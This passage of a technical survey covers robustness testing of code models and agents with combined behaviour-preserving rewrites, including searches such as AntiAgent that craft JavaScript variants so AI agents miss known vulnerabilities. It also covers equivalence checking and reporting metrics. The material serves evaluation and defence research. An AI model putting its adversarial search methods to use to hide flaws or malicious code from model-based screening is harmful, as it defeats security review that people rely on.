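With the most information, rewriting raised the agent's success rate by 25.9 percentage points on code with synthetic changes, but by only 3.5 points on code with natural ones. The rate on natural changes rose from about 30% to 33%, which was still 30.1 points below the rate on the original code.

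A likely reason is that synthetic changes leave recognisable traces. An agent can delete a block that never runs or replace an uninformative name with a better one. But a shared function looks like ordinary code, and the code doesn't show whether the original developer or a later transformation added it, so even an agent that knows the kind of change may not know where to reverse it.

This first stage resembles the normalisers in the previous section, but the agent's rewriting comes with no guarantee, so it may leave some changes in place or introduce new ones.

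The experiment tested the changes one at a time, so it doesn't show how well an agent could undo a combination. Zhu and colleagues expect varying the order of changes to make them harder to reverse. That is plausible when a later change rewrites code that an earlier one created, but order would matter less for changes in separate files.

### Two ways to search despite the cost

A search can use a substitute score instead of running the model. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) does this with GeneBench, a genetic search that makes short benchmark programs more like real software. Its 22 operators include renaming, adding nested conditions and moving code into a separate file.

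The search tries to make each program more complex while keeping it readable. It measures complexity in seven ways, such as the number of nested blocks and the number of possible paths through the code, and compares each measure with its average in real projects:

`complexity = average of min(program's value / real-project average, 1)`

A program that reaches half the real-project average on every measure scores 0.5. Readability is a similar score built from 13 measures, including line length and the number of variables.

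The search favours versions that no other version beats on both complexity and readability, rather than adding the two scores together. Suppose three versions have complexity and readability scores of (0.10, 0.75), (0.20, 0.68) and (0.18, 0.60). The third is worse than the second on both scores, so the search drops it. The first two stay because the first is more readable and the second is more complex. After an hour, or earlier if a version reaches the complexity target, GeneBench picks the most complex of the remaining versions.

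Chen and colleagues tested 13 models, most of them now old, such as Code Llama and GPT-4o. These models answered single prompts and did not work as agents. Their success rates fell by an average of 35.2% in relative terms. Across tasks, the drop ranged from 14.9% for predicting a program's input to 60.5% for translating Python into Java. The two reasoning models lost much less, 14.9% for o4-mini and 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

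Combining operators seems to have been essential. Operators were applied an average of 10.7 times in the final programs, and 12.8 times in those that turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Applying only one operator to each program hardly changed the models' results. However, the evolved programs were also much longer, with the average length in one benchmark rising from 49 tokens to 304, so the experiment can't separate the effect of combining operators from the effect of adding more code. The combined insertions in the security exercises are better evidence on this point, because their total length was about the same as a single insertion's.

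Fine-tuning helped but didn't remove the problem. Chen and colleagues trained two of the models on 106,000 other programs from the same search. The models' average drop was 17% after training, compared with 48% for one and 36% for the other before.

GeneBench waits until the search ends to check whether a version of the program misleads the model. This lets it try many combinations, but it may miss a simple one that would mislead the model more.

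Tian and colleagues instead ran an agent throughout their search, which makes their November 2026 study the closest of these to the attacks in earlier sections. Like Zhu and colleagues, they want to protect software from hostile searches for flaws. Their system, AntiAgent, builds a tree of program versions from each of 40 JavaScript programs with known flaws. Each new version adds changes to an earlier one, so versions deep in the tree combine changes from several steps.

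For each new version, the system checks that the flaw is still there and then runs the agent three times. A single change rarely makes a capable agent miss a flaw completely, so the system scores each run between 0 and 1 instead of recording a yes or no. The score rises if the agent misdescribes how the input reaches the flaw, names the wrong kind of flaw or takes longer than before. A run that reports no flaw scores 1. The system averages the three scores, which makes the search less likely to be misled by a chance failure.

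When the search always extended the highest-scoring version, it tended to repeat the same few ideas, which an agent could learn to recognise, so it sometimes extends a version with new kinds of change instead. The search ran for 300 rounds on each program, with up to 900 agent runs per program and 36,000 in total.

The researchers turned the successful changes into 111 reusable rules and applied them to 40 other JavaScript applications without a new search. After these changes, the four agents they tested found 52.0% to 60.7% fewer of the known flaws. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 found all of the flaws in the original applications and 45.0% of them in the changed versions. The search had used a different model, GLM-5.3, so changes found using one model also worked against others.

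These figures come from rules that worked on other programs, so a separate search on each of the 40 applications might have found more damaging combinations. The amount of added code does not explain why the rules were effective, since they made the applications 1.37 times their original size on average, while a conventional obfuscator made them 2.63 times as large and hid fewer flaws from every agent.

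## When can a robustness figure obtained from combined changes be trusted?

A robustness figure is unreliable unless the rewritten programs still behave like the originals. If a rewritten function no longer does what the original did, a clone detector is right to label the two as different, but the search still counts that label as a success.

No algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether the two behave the same, so researchers rely on rules they believe to be correct, tests with chosen or generated inputs, or proofs that work for limited kinds of code.

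### Rules that turn out to be wrong

Many published transformations described as preserving a program's behavior can change it. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 transformations from 28 publications and reused the published code for 39 of them. They applied each of the 39 to C and C++ functions from open-source projects and read up to 20 of the results for each. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what a function did.

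A single bad result was enough to reject a rule, so the 59% figure does not mean that 59% of the rewritten functions were broken. Some rejected rules may also be safe on the programs they were written for, such as the short contest programs rewritten by Quiring and colleagues' authorship attack, which was one source of the code. The 16 rules that passed could still have faults, since a rule that breaks one function in 20 has a 36% chance of passing a check of 20 functions.

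A rule can also look safe inside one function but fail because of code elsewhere. Mahmud and colleagues give the example of a loop rewrite that calls Python's built-in `next`. If the surrounding file defines its own `next`, the rewritten loop calls that one instead. Some programs inspect their own variables while they run, so even adding an unused variable can change the result.

### Name collisions

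Renaming fails when the new name is already in use. If a careless tool renames `best` to `run` in `longest_run`, the two variables become one:

```python
def f(bits):
    run = run = 0
    for bit in bits:
        if bit == 1:
            run = run + 1
            run = max(run, run)
        else:
            run = 0
    return run
```

This function returns the number of 1s at the end of the list, not the length of the longest run. For `[1, 1, 0, 1]` it returns 1 instead of 2. But it raises no error, and it passes any test in which the longest run comes last, such as `[0, 1, 1]`.

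Two renamings that are safe separately can cause a fault together, which testing each one alone would never reveal. Renaming `best` to `total` is safe, and so is renaming `run` to `total`, but doing both merges the variables. A tool therefore has to check for collisions in the current, already transformed program, not in the original.

### What tests and proofs can miss

Mahmud and colleagues first applied each of their 14 transformations alone, at every possible site in three large projects, and about 43,000 unit tests gave the same results as before. They then ran tests again on every finished variant before giving it to an agent. The second check can catch faults that appear only when transformations are combined, but both checks miss any behaviour that the tests don't cover.

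Fuzzing runs the two versions on many generated inputs and compares the results. It would quickly expose the faulty function above, which gives the right answer for only 8 of the 16 possible lists of length four. Ten random lists of that length would all miss the fault about one time in a thousand. Rare faults are much harder to find. If a fault affects one input in a million, a test of 100,000 random inputs will miss it about 90% of the time.

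A proof that two programs are equivalent can cover every input. HEC, the checker by Yin and colleagues, puts both programs into one e-graph and applies its rewriting rules. If the programs end up in the same equivalence class, they are equivalent, provided that the rules and the translation into the e-graph are correct. HEC processed over 100,000 lines of code in 40 minutes and found two kinds of error in an existing compiler tool: one made loops run when they should not have, and the other changed the order in which merged loops read and wrote data. However, HEC works on a compiler's internal language and covers a limited range of changes. Two programs may also be equivalent even if HEC fails to connect them, because it may lack the rule needed.

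The result of a check also depends on what counts as the same behaviour. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu and colleagues read through 63 transformations in three projects and judged 58 equivalent to the original code. The other five changed how the code handles missing values. In one compression library, for example, the original code crashed when the compressor name was missing, while the transformed code chose a default compressor. Zhu and colleagues accepted these five changes because the inputs in their test could not trigger the difference. This is reasonable for their experiment, but the changes would fail Mahmud and colleagues' definition, which requires the same result on every possible input.

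### How small error rates grow

If each step of a composition independently preserves behaviour 98% of the time, three steps are all correct about 94% of the time, and ten steps about 82%. Errors accumulate across sites in the same way. If a rule is correct at 9,999 of every 10,000 sites, a variant with 5,000 rewritten sites has a 61% chance of being correct throughout. Real errors often have a shared cause, such as a program that inspects its own variables, so they may affect fewer programs than this calculation suggests.

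Searching makes the errors that tests miss more serious. Suppose a search tries 1,000 rewrites of a program against a clone detector, and 20 of them break the program but still pass the tests. The detector correctly labels all 20 as different from the original, and it wrongly labels 10 of the intact rewrites as different too. The broken rewrites are only 2% of the candidates but two thirds of the apparent successes.

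When a transformation changes a program's behaviour, a tester can discard the transformation or only the broken program. In their study of security tools for Rust, Zhang and colleagues discarded a generated transformation if it changed the behaviour of any validation program. Hooda and colleagues discarded only the broken programs, after every step of the search. Their method leaves more transformations to search with, but its results depend more on the quality of each program's tests.

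A single check at the end is enough to validate the final program if it compares that program with the original. But broken programs often get high scores, so without earlier checks they can fill the beam, and the search wastes its remaining steps on programs it will have to reject. Checking every step also shows which transformation caused the fault. However, it requires more test runs and rejects some valid sequences, such as one that renames a function in one step and updates its callers in the next.

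### Whether anyone would write the program

A rewritten program can be correct and still look unlike anything a programmer would write. Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, studied how much this affects tests of bug-repair tools. After interviewing four experienced developers, they defined a change as unnatural if it makes the code harder to read or breaks its conventions.

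Ten other developers then rated 1,098 rewritten versions of 220 real Java bugs, with five ratings for each version. The researchers called a change natural or unnatural only if at least four of the five raters agreed. By this standard, about 58% of the changes were natural, 20% were unnatural and 22% were disputed. Changes to whole statements were rated unnatural most often, at over 60%, compared with 16% of renamings. In one example, reversing an if-else that contained a further chain of conditions left the code correct but harder to follow.

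The researchers ran seven repair tools on the rewritten bugs. The table shows the percentage of correct repairs each tool lost, first with all the changes and then with only the natural ones.

| Repair tool | All changes | Natural changes only |
|---|---|---|
| RewardRepair | 35.6 | 28.6 |
| SequenceR | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| SelfAPR | 25.5 | 22.5 |
| RepairLLama | 23.2 | 23.1 |
| AlphaRepair | 17.9 | 11.8 |
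| Recoder | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| Incoder | 9.0 | 1.5 |

Incoder's loss almost disappears when the test includes only natural changes, while RepairLLama's stays the same. The choice of changes also affects which tool looks more robust. RewardRepair loses more than SequenceR with all the changes, but slightly less with the natural ones.

Unnatural transformations caused 24.6% of the changes in repair quality, and Le-Cong and colleagues call these changes false alarms. Most of the tools' weakness therefore remains when only natural transformations are counted. Unnatural transformations made up about 20% of the test, so each one was only around 1.4 times as likely as a natural one to alter the result.

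The study rated one transformation at a time. If 58% of single transformations are natural and the ratings are independent, all the transformations in a combination of three would be natural only about 20% of the time. Even three natural transformations could produce an odd program together, so a tester needs to rate the finished program.

### Measuring naturalness without human raters

Rating the 1,098 changes took about 60 working hours and cost around $800. The raters agreed only moderately, which suggests that naturalness is partly subjective.

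Le-Cong and colleagues tried to automate the judgement by measuring how much harder the rewritten code was for a language model to predict. Given one natural and one unnatural change, this measure would rank them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure may be useful for sorting a large set of changes, but it is too weak to replace human raters.

Edit size is easier to measure than whether a programmer would plausibly make a change, but it is often a misleading substitute. Renaming `val1` to `b5saeqw1` in a three-line function is a small edit that no programmer would make, whereas moving repeated code into a shared function may change dozens of lines and improve the program. Edit size is more useful for checking whether a combination of changes did more damage than a single change just by altering more code.

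Limits on readability have a similar weakness, because they can let through programs that it is hard to imagine anyone writing. GeneBench, the genetic search by Chen and colleagues, discards versions that fall below a readability threshold. One program it accepted starts a separate thread to capitalise one letter, then runs a statistical test on six fixed numbers and ignores the result. This program scored 9.62 out of 10 on a standard style checker, slightly higher than the 9.45 for code from a real astronomy project.

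### Ugly code in security tests and reliability tests

Researchers disagree about whether unnatural changes belong in a robustness test. Le-Cong and colleagues argue that developers should deal with common variations first, because fixing a model's response to code that nobody writes wastes effort. But someone hiding malicious code from a detector does not need it to look natural, so a test that excludes unnatural programs would miss attacks that work.

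Each position makes sense for a different use. A company that wants to know how often a repair tool will fail on its developers' code should test the tool on changes those developers make, at roughly the frequency they make them. A company that uses a model to screen hostile code should test the model on any change that preserves the behaviour the company cares about. If a person will also review the code, readability still matters, because a strange program may get past the model but alert the reviewer.

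A single figure that mixes natural and unnatural changes doesn't measure robustness to either kind well, so testers should report the two separately. The share of natural changes may be small. In Le-Cong and colleagues' study, 71 bugs had at least one rewrite of a whole statement, but only 18 had a natural one.

### Average, worst of several, and worst found

Even when the programs are valid and suit the purpose of the test, the figure depends on how the tester combines the results. An average gives the chance that the model answers a randomly drawn variant correctly. A worst-case measure counts a problem as solved only if the model is correct on every variant tested.

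ReCode, a benchmark for models that write code, uses the second approach. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, make s random variants of each problem for each transformation, usually with s = 5. Each variant uses one kind of transformation, but the same measures work for compositions. Robust pass is the share of problems that the model solves in all the variants, and robust drop compares this with its ordinary score:

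`robust drop = (ordinary score − robust pass) / ordinary score`

One model in the study, CodeGen-16B, solved 57.1% of the original problems in a set of short Python tasks. It solved only 3.8% in every variant with rewritten code, a robust drop of 93.3%. This figure depends on the number of variants, because a problem counted as solved only if the model was correct on every version of it, and the six transformations in this category produced up to 30 versions.

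Suppose a model fails on 5% of variants on average. Its worst-case score depends on where those failures are:

| Variants per problem | Failures spread evenly (%) | Failures all on the same problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 77 | 95 |
| 30 | 21 | 95 |

In the middle column, every variant of every problem has an independent 5% chance of failure. In the last column, the model fails on every variant of 5% of the problems and never on the others. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but an attacker who can try 30 variants of each problem would make the first model fail on most problems and the second on only 5%.

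Worst-case scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same number of variants. Wang and colleagues found that scores dropped further as they increased the number of variants from 1 to 10, and they recommend five as a compromise between the strength of the test and the computation it requires. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) also reports how often a model passes only some of its five variants, which distinguishes a model that fails on one variant from one that fails on all of them.

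An average also leaves out how many results changed. With natural changes to the code, AlphaRepair produced better repairs for 16 of 204 bugs and worse ones for 17. ReCode's third measure, robust relative, counts results that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In tests of models that write formal checks for hardware designs, *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) counts results that change from right to wrong separately for the same reason.

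The worst case found among five random variants or by a guided search is only a lower limit on the possible damage, because a better search may find a worse one.

A failed search supports a weaker conclusion if it draws variants at random. If a model with repeatable answers is correct on all 300 variants drawn, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of such variants. But 1% of the 4 × 10³² versions of `longest_run` is 4 × 10³⁰ programs, and an attacker needs to find only one that the model gets wrong. The conclusion also applies only to the kinds of variant the test could have drawn.

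### Comparing attacks at the same budget

Almost any search succeeds more often when it is allowed more queries. Suppose each random variant of a program has a 1% chance of fooling a model. Random search then succeeds 63% of the time with 100 queries and 80% of the time with about 160. A new attack that succeeds 80% of the time with 1,000 queries would look better than random search with 100 queries, even though it needs about six times as many queries as random search to reach the same success rate.

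A fair comparison gives every search the same number of queries, the same transformations and the same candidate names. It also counts the queries in failed attempts and any preparation, such as training an agent or learning which names usually work. If one search spends most of its time running tests or generating rewrites with another language model, the comparison also needs a limit on time or money. Reporting the success rate at several budgets is best, because one search may be better with 100 queries and another with 10,000.

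A tester evaluating a defence should attack the model with the same budget before and after applying it, and should run a new search each time instead of reusing the old adversarial programs.

### When the worst case is only bad luck

Models that give different answers on different runs create another problem. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on a task, and a tester makes 21 variants that don't change that rate. The tester runs the agent three times on each variant and picks the one with the most failures.

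The chance of three failures on a particular variant is 0.4³ = 6.4%. The chance that this happens on at least one of the 21 is

`1 − (1 − 0.064)²¹ ≈ 75%`

The tester will probably find a variant on which the agent failed every time and may conclude that the change lowered the agent's success rate from 60% to zero, although none of the variants did any harm.

The solution is to run the agent again on the chosen variant and estimate its effect from the new runs alone, because the tester chose the variant for its bad results in the first three runs. If the variant is harmless, the agent should succeed in about 12 of 20 new runs, and the chance of seven or fewer successes is about 2%.

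As a control, the tester can also repeat the whole search with 21 identical copies of the unchanged program. In this example, this search would also find an apparent worst case 75% of the time. The same control corrects attack success rates that count only tasks the agent solved at first. An agent with a 60% success rate will fail 40% of those tasks on a second run even if nobody changes the code.

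Running each variant only once, as Mahmud and colleagues did, gives the most precise estimate of the average for a given number of runs. It can't identify the worst variant, because one failure could easily be chance. Their results for single tasks are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero in only 14 of 432 task-agent pairs, and about 22 would do so by chance if nothing had any effect and the intervals were exact. Their overall averages are stronger evidence, since chance would explain only about one of the six significant drops.

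### What an evaluation should report

Asgari and colleagues recommend that studies publish the number of queries, the amount of code changed, the running time and the uncertainty in their results. For tests of combined changes, a reader needs at least the following:

- the transformations, the names and sites they could use, and the largest number of steps
- how the researchers checked behaviour, whether they did so after every step, and how many programs they rejected
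- separate results for changes that programmers would make and for other changes
- the original score, the average score over variants and the worst-case score, with the number of variants behind each
- the full budget of the search, and the result of a random search with the same budget
- for models with variable answers, the number of runs, confidence intervals, new runs on the worst case and a control with unchanged code.
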